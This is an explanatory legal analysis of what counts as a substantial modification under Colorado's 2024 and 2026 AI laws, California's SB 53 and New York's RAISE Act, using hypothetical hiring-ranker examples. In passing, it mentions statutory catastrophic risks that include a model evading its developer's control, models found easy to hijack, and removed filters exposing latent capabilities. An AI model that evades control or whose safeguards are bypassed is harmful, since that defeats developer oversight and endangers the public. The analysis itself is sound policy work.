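# Substantial modification definitions in US state AI laws

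## How AI systems change after release, and which state laws apply

Several US states have passed laws that require companies to disclose or assess the risks of their AI products, and some of those duties apply again when a company changes a product it has already released. Legislators have to decide which changes are large enough to trigger those duties. Colorado's legislature has done this twice, in a 2024 act on AI and discrimination and in the 2026 law that replaced it. California did it for the most powerful general-purpose models in SB 53, as did New York in the RAISE Act. Colorado's term is "intentional and substantial modification", while California and New York use "substantially modified version".

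### What can change

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. An AI system is what people use. It combines a model with standing instructions, filters, settings, a screen to type into, and tools such as web search, and thousands of systems can use the same model.

Suppose a software vendor licenses a language model from a large AI lab, uses it to build a product that ranks job applicants, and sells the product to employers. Almost every part of that product can change after the first employer starts using it, and the lab, the vendor and the employer can each make changes.

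The lab may train the model further, on new text or through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behavior that scores well. This changes the model's weights and may change what it can do. The lab can keep the same product name, and the vendor may notice only that the rankings have changed.

Fine-tuning is a shorter round of extra training, usually on a narrow set of examples, and customers often do it themselves. The employer might fine-tune the ranker on ten years of its own hiring records. The ranker would probably then suit the company better, but it might also have picked up any prejudice in those records without the vendor or the lab knowing. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required a business that customised a system with its own data to describe the categories of that data in a written assessment.

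Some systems keep learning from live data. A system that ranks job applicants, for example, might adjust itself every week based on which applicants managers chose to interview. Nobody decides on any particular change, and there may be no release date or version number, but after a year the system may rank people quite differently than it did when the employer bought it. Legislators who attach duties to deliberate changes must decide how to treat these changes. Colorado's 2024 law exempted some of them if the business using the system had planned for them.

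Other changes don't alter the model's weights. One example is an edit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Adding a sentence that tells the ranker to prefer unbroken employment takes a minute, and it will probably lower the ranking of people who took years off to raise children or recover from an illness. New tools can have a larger effect. With web search, the ranker can read applicants' social media posts, and a general-purpose model that gains the ability to run code can carry out steps that it could previously only describe.

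Developers can also change a system's safeguards, which include refusals trained into the model, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, and limits on who gets access. Removing a filter leaves the model unchanged but lets the public get different answers from it. This is mostly a side issue if the concern is discriminatory hiring, but it may be the most important change if the concern is help with biological weapons, because the model already had that capability and the filter kept it from the public.

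The statutes only loosely follow the distinction engineers draw between a model and a system. Colorado's laws cover systems, and the 2026 law lists patches, model parameters and default settings among the things an update can involve. California's SB 53 covers models, but it defines an AI model as "an engineered or machine-based system" (enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025), so the word "model" does not settle whether adding a tool or loosening a filter counts as changing a model.

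### Why a report at release is not enough

A report or an assessment describes one version of a product on one date. If a law required it only at release, a company could publish a careful account of a modest first version, train the model further for a year, and never have to produce another document. Ordinary product development would lead to this, even without bad intentions. Someone who relied on the old report could then be badly wrong about the product's risks.

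A trigger that is too broad would bury the few reports worth reading, because software companies ship small changes constantly and each would require a new report. A developer that found a hole in a safeguard would also have a reason to hold back the fix and bundle it with the next big release. In Colorado, whoever modifies a system in a way the statute covers becomes a developer and takes on a developer's duties. A consultancy that adjusts the applicant ranker for its clients might therefore owe them paperwork about a product it did not build.

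If the trigger is too narrow, a developer could make twelve monthly updates, each too small to report, that together produce what is really a new model. Much therefore depends on whether the developer compares each new version with the last one it shipped or the last one it assessed. A rule that covers only training would miss changes to the system prompt and the filter. A rule based on increased risk would cover those changes, but the developer would have to assess each one at least roughly to find out whether the rule requires an assessment.

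### Laws about decisions and laws about catastrophes

Colorado's 2024 act covered high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A consequential decision is one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on a person's access to education, work, credit, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services, or on what the person pays for them. The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact that disfavours people because of their race, age, disability or another protected characteristic.

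The replacement, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, still concerns consequential decisions, but its list of them leaves out legal services. It applies to "covered ADMT", meaning automated decision-making technology that materially influences such a decision. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the new law eliminates risk assessment programs, impact assessments and the duty to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and relies instead on disclosure and limited consumer rights.

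Both Colorado laws divide duties between developers and deployers. A developer builds a system, or modifies one in a way the statute covers. A deployer is a business that uses the system to make or inform decisions about people. In the hiring example, the vendor is a developer and the employer is a deployer. Under the 2026 law, the lab may also be a developer if it designed or marketed its model as a component for such products.

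The main document that the 2024 act required of deployers was an impact assessment. It would have covered the system's purpose and intended uses, any known or reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination and the steps taken against it, the kinds of input data, the outputs, the performance measures, and the monitoring after deployment. Deployers would have had to repeat the assessment at least once a year and after an intentional and substantial modification.

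California and New York have passed laws aimed at rare, very large harms. California's SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or extortion without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, uses almost the same wording.

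Both states define a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications by the developer, so a change after release can bring a model under the law for the first time. If a lab uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning a year later, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the model becomes a frontier model.

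Computing power is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that, by outside estimates, only a few models had passed the law's computing threshold by October 2025, though other major labs were likely to pass it soon. It also noted that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

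A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Neither the applicant-ranking vendor nor the employer is one. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide to the New York act, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the definition excludes companies that only use, license, host or build applications on other firms' models. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year.

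The transparency report corresponds to Colorado's impact assessment, but it is public and comes from the developer. A frontier developer must publish one before or while deploying a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must include the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, as well as the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. A developer can put all of this in a system card, the longer technical document that labs commonly publish with a new model.

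The statutes define "deploy" differently. In Colorado's 2024 act, it means to use a system, so the employer deploys the ranker. In California and New York, it means to make a model available to someone else, so the lab deploys it. Giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment in those two states.

### Where each law stands

Colorado's 2024 act is not in force, but claims that it is or soon will be are easy to find. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, with a start date of February 1, 2026 (Foley & Lardner, *Colorado Passes New AI Law to Protect Consumer Interactions*). Legislators later moved the start to June 30, 2026, but Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30*, published on June 8, 2026, still gave the old start date.

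The replacement's text may have added to the confusion. Its general effective date is January 1, 2027, and no separate clause cancels the June date, so someone reading it literally could think the old duties applied for the six months in between. Practitioners do not read it that way. Morrison Foerster wrote that the 2024 act "will not take effect", and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, described it in November as "never implemented".

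The new Colorado law could still be delayed. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gave its effective date as January 1, 2027, unless a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI delayed it. The state's draft rules of October 6 kept that date, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), which asked for more time on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce.

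SB 53 has bound frontier developers since January 1, 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) lists some provisions for 2027, but most of those are tasks for the state, such as publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the New York legislature passed its act in June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. The amendment moved the start date from 90 days after the bill became law to January 1, 2027.

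| Law | Signed | Later changes | Status in December 2026 | Effective date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado Senate Bill 24-205 (the 2024 act) | May 17, 2024 | Start moved from February 1 to June 30, 2026; replacement signed May 14, 2026 | Replaced; never took effect | None |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 (the 2026 law) | May 14, 2026 | Draft rules issued October 6, 2026 | Not yet in force | January 1, 2027 |
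| California SB 53 | September 29, 2025 | – | In force | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 19, 2025 | Amendment signed March 27, 2026 | Not yet in force | January 1, 2027 |

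## Colorado's 2024 definition and its exemption for planned learning

Colorado's 2024 act classified changes by their effect on discrimination, regardless of size. A vendor could make its product far more capable without taking on new duties, while a five-minute edit could require the vendor and all its customers to write new documents. Legislators replaced the act before it took effect, so nobody applied the definition to a real update. Anyone interpreting it can rely only on its wording, the rest of the act and the earlier drafts.

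### What counted as a modification

The definition is in subsection (10) of the Colorado Revised Statutes' *§ 6-1-1701. Definitions* (2024). Paragraph (a) covers a "deliberate change made to" an AI system if the change "results in any new reasonably foreseeable risk" of algorithmic discrimination. Paragraph (b) exempts some changes that come from a system's own learning.

"Deliberate" describes the change, so the person making it need not have intended or even noticed a discriminatory effect. A vendor that adds an input to its applicant ranker has made a deliberate change, whatever the input turns out to do. If a failed data transfer cuts off the second page of every résumé, the rankings may become worse for older applicants, whose résumés tend to be longer, but the change is not deliberate because nobody decided on it. The definition does not specify who must make the change, so a developer,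 a deployer or an outside consultant could each do it.

"Change" is broad because the act defined an "artificial intelligence system" as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. Changes aren't limited to a model's weights, so a new system prompt, an extra data source or a looser filter would all seem to qualify. New uses fit less easily. If an employer buys a system to rank applicants for warehouse jobs and then uses it to choose managers, the risks may be quite different. But the employer has changed only how it uses the system, and the words "made to" suggest that the definition doesn't cover this.

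The words "results in" require the change to cause the risk, but no one has to suffer discrimination. The first printed version of the bill was looser, covering a change to a high-risk system that "creates, or potentially creates, any new risk". Dropping "potentially" may have mattered little, because a risk is already a possibility of harm.

Although the term includes the word "substantial", the definition sets no minimum size for the change or the risk, and the phrase "any new" suggests that even a small added risk counts. A company therefore could not have defended an update by showing that the added risk was slight or that the system had improved overall. If a vendor retrains the ranker to remove a bias against women, and the new version foreseeably marks down older applicants, the system may be fairer on balance, but the definition still applies because the age risk is new.

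It is less clear what makes a risk new. Suppose the ranker already scores women slightly lower for engineering jobs, the employer's assessment records this, and an update doubles the gap. Read literally, this is an old risk that has grown. That reading is probably the stronger one, because the drafters knew how to describe a growing risk. An earlier draft, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024), used the words "materially increases the risk" in its definition of algorithmic discrimination, but required a "new" risk in its definition of a modification. The argument against the literal reading is that the risk is new for some women, who would have got an interview before the update and now won't. Anyone relying on the old assessment would certainly be misled.

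The wording ties the new risk to the particular change, which suggests comparing the system immediately before and after that change. Splitting a big update into small ones would not have helped a developer much, because even a small update would count if it added a foreseeable new risk. Changes that caused harm only in combination might still have escaped notice until the deployer's next yearly assessment.

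"Reasonably foreseeable" is an objective test. It covers risks a sensible company would have anticipated, even if the company in question did not. A vendor that gives its ranker applicants' home postcodes cannot claim that racial bias was unforeseeable, because the link between neighborhood and race is well known. Effects that only testing would reveal are harder to judge. For example, a retrained model might score applicants with foreign degrees lower for reasons nobody could guess from the training data, but comparing a few thousand test applications would quickly reveal the pattern. Whether that risk is foreseeable depends on how much testing a reasonable company does before it releases an update, which the act did not specify.

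The last element, algorithmic discrimination, covers only "unlawful" differential treatment or impact. An update that puts people without a degree at a disadvantage therefore matters only if it burdens a protected group in a way the law forbids. Impact alone is enough, so the discrimination need not be intentional. The act also excluded some uses of a system from the term, including use solely to test it for discrimination or to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A change that created a risk only in those uses would not have counted as a substantial modification.

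Together, these elements make a model's capability nearly irrelevant. A lab could train a general-purpose model until it could design a pathogen or break into a power company's network, and if the model still treated every protected group as before, the lab would have made no intentional and substantial modification. But if one of the lab's customers added graduation year to the data its applicant-ranking system uses, that change would very likely count, because graduation year reveals age quite accurately.

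In practice, the gap would have been narrower for hiring systems. If a vendor replaces the model in its ranker with a much better one, the new model will rank some applicants differently, and the vendor cannot tell whether the changes disadvantage a protected group until it compares the two versions. A large upgrade could stay outside the definition, but a careful vendor would have wanted a documented bias test before relying on that.

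### What a modification would have set off

The act attached three main consequences to an intentional and substantial modification.

| Consequence | Who it fell on | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A new impact assessment | Deployers of the modified system | 90 days after the modification became available |
| An updated public statement | The developer that made the modification | 90 days after making it |
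| Developer status | Whoever made the modification | None; the status followed from the change itself |

As passed by the Colorado General Assembly, the act required the most documentation from deployers. They had to complete an assessment every year and another within 90 days after any modification "is made available".

Because the deadline came after the change, a modified ranker could have screened applicants for three months before the employer had to write anything about it. Under a literal reading, the 90 days began when the update became available, even if the employer had not installed it, so an employer that waited four months to install it would have missed the deadline before using the new version. A court might well have avoided that odd result, perhaps by treating an update as available only when the deployer could use it.

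An assessment that followed a modification had to contain everything in an ordinary one, plus a statement of how closely the deployer's use of the system had matched the developer's intended uses. The employer that bought the ranker for warehouse jobs and then used it to choose managers would have had to disclose the new use in that statement, even though it was probably not itself a modification.

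Several provisions reduced the work of assessment. The deployer had to report only what it reasonably knew or could obtain. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law would suffice if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. Deployers had to keep every past assessment for at least three years after they last deployed the system. This would have left a dated record of the modifications each deployer recognized, but not of those it missed or decided did not count.

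Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees were exempt from the assessment if they did not train the system on their own data, used it for the purposes the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. The system could keep learning, but only from data other than the deployer's own. A small firm whose ranker learned from the firm's own recruiters would have lost the exemption.

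A developer's public statement was much shorter than an assessment. The developer had to summarize, on its website or in a public inventory, the types of high-risk systems it had built or modified and currently offered, and how it managed the risks of discrimination that building or modifying them might create. It had to keep the statement accurate and update it within 90 days of a modification. Because the statement covered types of systems, an employer reading it would not necessarily have learned that version 4.2 of a particular ranker now used graduation years.

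The two deadlines could also have left an employer little time to use the vendor's public statement in its assessment. If a vendor finished a modification on March 1 and released it on April 1, its statement would have been due by May 30 and the employer's assessment by June 30. An employer that waited for the statement might have had only a month left. The vendor did have to give deployers the information they needed for their assessments, as far as feasible, but the act set no separate deadline for updating that information after a modification, so a sensible employer would have set one in its contract.

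Developer status was potentially the most burdensome of the three consequences. A consultancy that added an input to the ranker for several clients would have had to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination, and to give the clients the same documents as the original vendor. These included a summary of the types of training data, the system's known limitations, the measures for checking data sources for bias, and an account of how the system had been tested before it was offered. The consultancy might know none of this, but the act did not limit these documents to what a developer reasonably knew or could obtain, as it did for a deployer's assessment.

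An employer that changed only its own copy had fewer duties. A developer that was also the deployer did not have to produce the documents unless it provided the system to an unaffiliated deployer, and the public statement covered only systems that a developer made available to others. The employer would still have owed reasonable care as both a developer and a deployer.

A company could also have become a developer by adapting a system that had never been high-risk. If an employer wrote a system prompt that made a general chatbot rank job applicants, it would have deliberately changed the system and created a new risk of hiring discrimination. Once the employer used the rankings to choose whom to interview, the system would have been a high-risk AI system and the employer would have been its developer.

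### Changes that a system learns by itself

Paragraph (b) dealt with systems that keep learning from live data. It took a change to a high-risk AI system, or to the system's performance, out of the definition if four conditions held:

- The system continues to learn after a developer has made it available to a deployer, or after a deployer has put it into use.
- The change results from that learning.
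- The deployer, or a third party working for it, predetermined the change when completing the initial impact assessment.
- The system's technical documentation includes the change.

The statute joins these conditions with "and", so a company had to meet all of them to qualify for the exemption. A company could easily have missed this, because planning and documenting a change sounds like enough.

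A vendor might retrain its ranker every January on the past year's records and release the result as a new version. If the employer includes this schedule in its initial assessment and the vendor describes it in the technical documentation, both have foreseen the January release. But the version the employer uses from February to December does not learn. The vendor's engineers collect the records, train a successor and decide to release it, so it is hard to say that the employer's system "continues to learn" or that the change results from such learning.

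The amount of human intervention is probably a better guide than the calendar to whether the January release counts as continued learning. If engineers choose the data, adjust the training and approve the result, the change comes from them. The vendor can argue that the release is continued learning with long pauses, because the statute sets no minimum pace for learning and a yearly retraining can be the same technical operation as a weekly automatic update. The technical point is fair, but this reading would stretch the exemption to cover almost any planned release, and the drafters could have written a general exemption for planned updates if they had wanted one.

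Although the January version fell outside the exemption, it counted as a modification only if it created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination under paragraph (a). A retrained ranker that treated every protected group as before would not have counted.

Under the condition about the initial assessment, only the deployer or its contractor could predetermine a change, so a plan that existed only at the vendor was not enough, except perhaps where the employer had hired the vendor to carry out the assessment. If a hundred employers shared one ranker that learned from all of them, the same learned change might be exempt for the sixty that had described it in their initial assessments and a modification for the other forty. Whether the vendor had to update its public statement would then depend on documents that it may never have seen. The literal wording also required the description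 to be in the initial assessment, so an employer that first understood in its second year how the ranker learned would be too late if it described this in that year's assessment.

The act also left unclear who would have had to prove that the learning exemption's conditions were met. It placed the burden of proof on companies that relied on the exemptions in its section on other legal obligations, but the learning exemption is in the definitions.

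Learned changes seem to count as "deliberate" under paragraph (a), and so to need the exemption in paragraph (b). Although nobody decides what the ranker will learn in a given week, the changes follow from someone's deliberate decision to switch the learning on and leave it on. If paragraph (a) didn't cover them, paragraph (b) would have no effect, and courts usually avoid reading a provision that way. Legislators would also have had little reason to require planning and documentation for changes that were outside the act anyway. These arguments aren't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write exemptions only to reassure people. Updates that an engineer reviews each week before they go live are more clearly deliberate.

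"Predetermined" is the hardest word in the exemption to interpret. If it means that the deployer must know the particular change in advance, almost no learned change could qualify, because what the ranker learns depends on what managers do next year. A deployer that already knew the result would not need the system to learn it. For the exemption to be useful, the word must cover things the deployer can decide in advance, such as which data the system learns from, how often it updates, which parts of it may change, and by how much.

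The drafting history supports this looser reading. The Senate committee's draft required an impact assessment to describe the "oversight process" that the deployer had set up. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) expanded this to the "oversight, use, and learning process", and the enacted act kept the longer phrase. Deployers would therefore have described the learning process in the assessment anyway, so it is what they would most likely predetermine.

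Under the looser reading, describing the planned learning process is enough to qualify for the exemption. A system that ranks job applicants could then learn to prefer younger ones while following that process exactly, and the employer would not have to assess it again until the next annual assessment was due. Limits on what the system may learn would reduce this problem, and a regulator could reasonably have required them, but the statute did not mention them.

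### A hiring screener that learns from recruiters

Suppose the act had taken effect, and a company with 400 employees bought a hiring screener that scores each applicant on 20 fields from the application form. Every week the screener adjusts the weight of each field based on which applicants the company's recruiters chose to interview. The company's initial impact assessment and the vendor's technical documentation both list the 20 fields, the weekly schedule, the source of the data and a cap on how far any field's weight may move in a month.

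Six months later the screener has learned to mark down applicants with gaps in employment, because recruiters tended to pass over them. This creates a new risk of sex and disability discrimination, which a reasonable company could have foreseen. If the learning counts as deliberate, paragraph (a) applies.

The exemption probably applies too. The screener was still learning, the change came from that learning, and the documentation described the process. The company had also planned the process and its limits in the initial assessment. The exemption fails on the stricter reading of "predetermined", because nobody had written down beforehand that employment gaps would come to lower people's scores. The company could wait for its next yearly assessment on the looser reading. It would still have owed applicants reasonable care in the meantime, and if it discovered that the screener had caused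 discrimination, it would have had to notify the attorney general within 90 days.

Now the vendor adds a 21st field, the distance between an applicant's home and the office. The vendor has a sensible reason, since people with long commutes may leave sooner. But in a city with segregated housing, this distance can stand in for race. The change is deliberate, and the new risk is easy to foresee. The exemption covers only changes that result from the screener's learning, and an engineer added this field. The exemption would not apply even if the company had noted in its initial assessment that the vendor planned to add commuting distance that year.

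The vendor might add the field with a weight of zero, so that no score changes on the day of release, and let the screener learn from recruiters how much distance should count. It could then argue that adding the field created no risk and that any later change was learning. This argument ought to fail because anyone who gives a learning system a new input can foresee that the system may start to use it, so the risk arguably results from adding the field. And if the later learning is the relevant change, the company did not predetermine it, because the initial assessment covered 20 fields and commuting distance was not among them.

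The company would have 90 days from the update's release to complete a new assessment, including the statement comparing its use of the screener with the vendor's intended uses. The vendor would have to update its public statement. If the company had added the field itself, it would also have become a developer, but it would have been exempt from most of a developer's paperwork as long as it did not provide the modified screener to others. A company with 40 employees would have had much the same duties, because its screener learned from its own recruiters' choices and so the exemption for small deployers did not apply.

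### How the wording developed

The definition of a modification in Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205 went through at least three versions in the four weeks before the bill passed. The bill reached the Senate on April 10, 2024, according to DataGuidance's *Colorado* (2024). It passed the Senate on May 3 and the House on May 8, according to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

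The introduced bill defined substantial modification separately for high-risk and generative AI systems. For a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring, the term covered a deliberate change that created, or might create, any new risk of algorithmic discrimination, with no exemption for learning. For a generative system, meaning one that can produce text, images or other synthetic content, it covered a change that affected the system's "compliance" or changed its purpose, but not changes the system learned after deployment.

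The Senate Judiciary Committee's amendment replaced the whole text. It introduced the phrase "reasonably foreseeable", added the four-part exemption for learning in high-risk systems, and gave general-purpose AI models their own test. A change to such a model would count as a substantial modification if it affected compliance, materially changed the purpose of the system, or created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under this draft, a lab might have made a substantial modification that had no effect on discrimination, for example by turning a writing assistant into an agent that operates a computer.

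Senator Robert Rodriguez, the bill's Senate sponsor, then offered the floor amendment, which removed the test for general-purpose models and left the definition as it stands in the enacted act. That test was the only part of the definition under which a change of purpose counted by itself. The law blog Byte Back (2024) reported that the section on general-purpose models was removed to narrow the bill's focus and address stakeholders' concerns, including some raised at the committee hearing. Rice's *Colorado AI Act Two-Pager Cheat Sheet*, a summary from the Future of Privacy Forum, still lists general-purpose systems in the definition of a developer and cites section numbers from the drafts, so the reference to those systems may be left over from an earlier version.

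The definition of algorithmic discrimination also changed late. The floor amendment still defined it as a condition in which using a system "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment or impact. Combined with the definition of a modification, this required a new risk of a material increase in risk, which is hard to understand and even harder to test for. The enacted act instead covers a condition in which use of the system "results in" unlawful treatment or impact. This wording is clearer, but it drops "materially", the only word in the linked definitions that a company could have used to argue that a slight effect did not count.

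Industry groups tried to bring that word back before the act took effect. *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted*, a December 20, 2024 draft by the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet, and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce, would have limited the definition to a deliberate change that "materially increases the known risk of algorithmic discrimination". The groups called "reasonably foreseeable risks" vague and "known risks" more definite. They also proposed requiring no more than one assessment a year from any deployer, which would have removed much of the reason for having changes trigger a separate assessment.

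They were right that the enacted test was uncertain. Almost any change to a hiring system could conceivably disadvantage someone, and a cautious lawyer might have advised a client to treat every update as a modification. But the word "known" is a poor remedy, because a company learns about risks mainly by looking for them. A vendor that never compares its scores by race knows of no racial risk and would have nothing to file, while a competitor that tests every release would keep finding reasons to file documents. The word "materially" avoids this problem and would have dealt with much of the complaint about trivial updates. The proposal would also have widened the definition in one respect by dropping the word "new", so the update that doubled the ranker's known bias against women would clearly have counted.

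The software trade association BSA proposed a different definition in a marked-up copy of the act dated December 18, 2024, which is on the Colorado General Assembly's website. The markup kept "reasonably foreseeable" but would have counted a change to a high-risk AI system as a modification only if someone intentionally changed its "core capabilities" in a way that materially increased the risk of discrimination in consequential decisions. For a system that was not high-risk, a modification would have meant giving it a new intended purpose that made it high-risk.

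The clause about purpose improves on the enacted text because it directly describes the employer that turns a chatbot into an applicant ranker. The phrase "core capabilities," which BSA's draft did not define, is a worse idea. The hiring screener can score applicants with or without their commuting distance, so the vendor could say that adding this field did not change the screener's core capabilities, even though it is the sort of edit that creates a proxy for race.

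BSA also wanted a company that modified a high-risk AI system to be responsible only for the risk it introduced and the information it held or controlled. This would have helped the consultancy that had to document someone else's training data under the enacted act. BSA also proposed deleting the developer's 90-day deadline for updating its public statement, leaving only the general duty to keep the statement accurate. Legislators adopted none of these changes before they replaced the act.

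Virginia's legislature had meanwhile passed a similar bill, HB 2094, but the governor vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2, according to Plural Policy (2025). Under that bill, the Virginia General Assembly's *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), a change to an AI system had to create a "new material risk" of algorithmic discrimination to count as a substantial modification, which would have excluded the slight risks that Colorado's "any" covered. The bill counted risks that arose "at the time when the change is implemented and any time thereafter", so a change that looked harmless at first might have become a modification later, though one could also read the "and" as requiring the risk at both times. For general-purpose models, it kept a test much like the one Colorado's Senate had dropped, covering compliance, purpose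 and foreseeable discrimination.

Virginia's bill was also more lenient toward employers that adapted a product. It excluded a deployer's customization that had a legitimate business reason, stayed within the tool's purpose, and did not materially change the risks of discrimination. The exemption for learning required the deployer to include the predetermined change in its initial impact assessment, but did not mention technical documentation. But the bill was stricter than Colorado's act on timing. A deployer had to complete a new assessment before it used a "significant update", a phrase the bill's list of definitions did not explain, to make a consequential decision. If one new field counted as a significant update, the company in the hiring example would have had to assess commuting distance before it scored any applicants with the updated screener.

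## Colorado's 2026 replacement law

Colorado's 2026 law keeps the phrase "intentional and substantial modification" but redefines it as a change that materially changes the system's use. Under the 2024 act, a change counted if it created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A new category, the "material update", covers changes that affect a system's results even if its use stays the same. Developers must tell deployers about both kinds of change, but nobody has to assess the changed system for discrimination.

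### Why the legislature started again

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act*, Governor Polis signed the 2024 act despite worrying about its effect on innovation and competition, and some industry groups argued that its costs would burden small businesses most. Other states then failed to pass comparable laws, which left Colorado an outlier, and xAI challenged the act in court. Labor, consumer, civil rights and privacy groups still wanted to keep it. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal to a wider reaction against AI regulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to override state laws.

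After negotiations failed in 2025, Polis convened a working group to find a compromise. The group's March 2026 draft bill, *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (Colorado AI Policy Work Group, 2026), proposed repealing and replacing the 2024 act. Senators introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on May 1, and the legislature passed it eleven days later. The bill's official record, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), lists final votes of 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate.

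The signed act defines modifications, material updates and developers the same way as the bill that the Colorado General Assembly printed on May 1. So the legislature's 2026 amendments don't help explain these definitions, unlike the amendments that shaped the 2024 definition.

### A new use instead of a new risk

The new definition applies to any ADMT, the law's term for technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or a ranking, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The enacted text defines an intentional and substantial modification as a "deliberate change" to an ADMT that materially changes its "intended, documented, advertised, configured, or contracted use".

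A material change to any one of these counts as a modification. Suppose the vendor of the applicant ranker alters it to read rental histories and starts advertising it to landlords. The vendor has made a modification because the advertised use has changed, even if existing customers still rank only job applicants. The word "configured" probably matters most for customers, because they often set up a product themselves and can give it a use that its maker never advertised.

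The law does not define "material" or specify whose intentions or documents count. An employer might buy a tool to rank candidates for warehouse jobs, then adjust its settings to rank candidates for management. This changes the configured use, but the employer could argue that the change is not material because both uses are hiring. If the employer feeds in different applicants without changing any settings, the definition probably does not apply, because it requires a change to the technology itself. The 2024 definition had the same gap.

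Some updates are modifications under one law but not the other. Adding graduation years to the ranker would very likely have been a modification under the 2024 act, but it is not one under the 2026 law because the ranker still ranks job applicants. Adapting the ranker for landlords is a modification under the 2026 law even if the new version creates no foreseeable risk of discrimination. Under the same law, a vendor can put a far more powerful model into the same ranker without making a modification.

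The Senate's 2024 drafts and BSA's later proposal also counted some changes of purpose as substantial modifications, but their definitions included a test for discrimination. The 2026 law drops discrimination from the definition.

### Who becomes a developer

A business can become a developer by building or selling a covered ADMT, or by building a component meant for one. It also becomes a developer if it "intentionally and substantially modifies an ADMT such that it becomes a covered ADMT". This phrase uses a verb where the definition uses a noun, but nothing suggests that the drafters intended a different meaning.

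Modifying a system therefore makes a business a developer only if the system's use changes and the system was not already a covered ADMT. A consultancy that adds graduation years to a client's ranker no longer becomes a developer this way, because the ranker was already covered and its use has not changed. The consultancy might still be a developer for another reason, such as reselling the ranker or building the new input as a separate component.

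The wording fits general chatbots less well. The law excludes a chatbot from the definition of an ADMT if nobody intends or configures it for consequential decisions and its acceptable use policy forbids that use. An employer that configures such a chatbot to rank applicants ends the exclusion, but the employer has arguably not modified "an ADMT", because the chatbot was not one until the employer changed it. A court might avoid this problem by finding that the employer developed a covered ADMT, which would also make it a developer.

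The law also protects the original maker of an ADMT, who does not count as a developer if an unaffiliated business modifies the system in a way that changes its use. The legislature probably meant to free the vendor only from responsibility for the repurposed version, but read literally, the exemption could free it from its duties to all its customers once one of them repurposes the product. A component maker is also exempt if someone builds its component into a covered ADMT without the maker's actual knowledge.

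### Material updates and the duty to give notice

Material updates include most changes that don't alter a system's use. A material update is an update, patch, release, revision or new version of a covered ADMT that the developer knows, or reasonably should know, is likely to materially affect either the system's outputs or performance in a way relevant to its intended use, or the intended use that the developer has stated. Changes to software, model parameters, default settings and documentation can qualify.

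Adding graduation years to the ranker would probably be a material update, because the vendor should expect many scores to change. Replacing the model with a better one would probably be one too, because the test covers changes that improve the model as well as those that make it worse. A vendor that doesn't test a release still has the duty if a reasonable vendor would have known the release's likely effect.

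Unlike the 2024 definition, the replacement requires a change to be material. Suppose an update to a system that ranks applicants leaves 9,850 of 10,000 scores the same and lowers the other 150, nearly all of which belong to people who took time off work because of a disability. The vendor could say that a change to 1.5 percent of scores is not material. The better reading seems to be that the update is material if it wrongly rejects a whole group of applicants, because that matters a great deal to the system's intended use. But the statute does not mention effects on particular groups, so a vendor that looks only at average accuracy could easily miss the problem.

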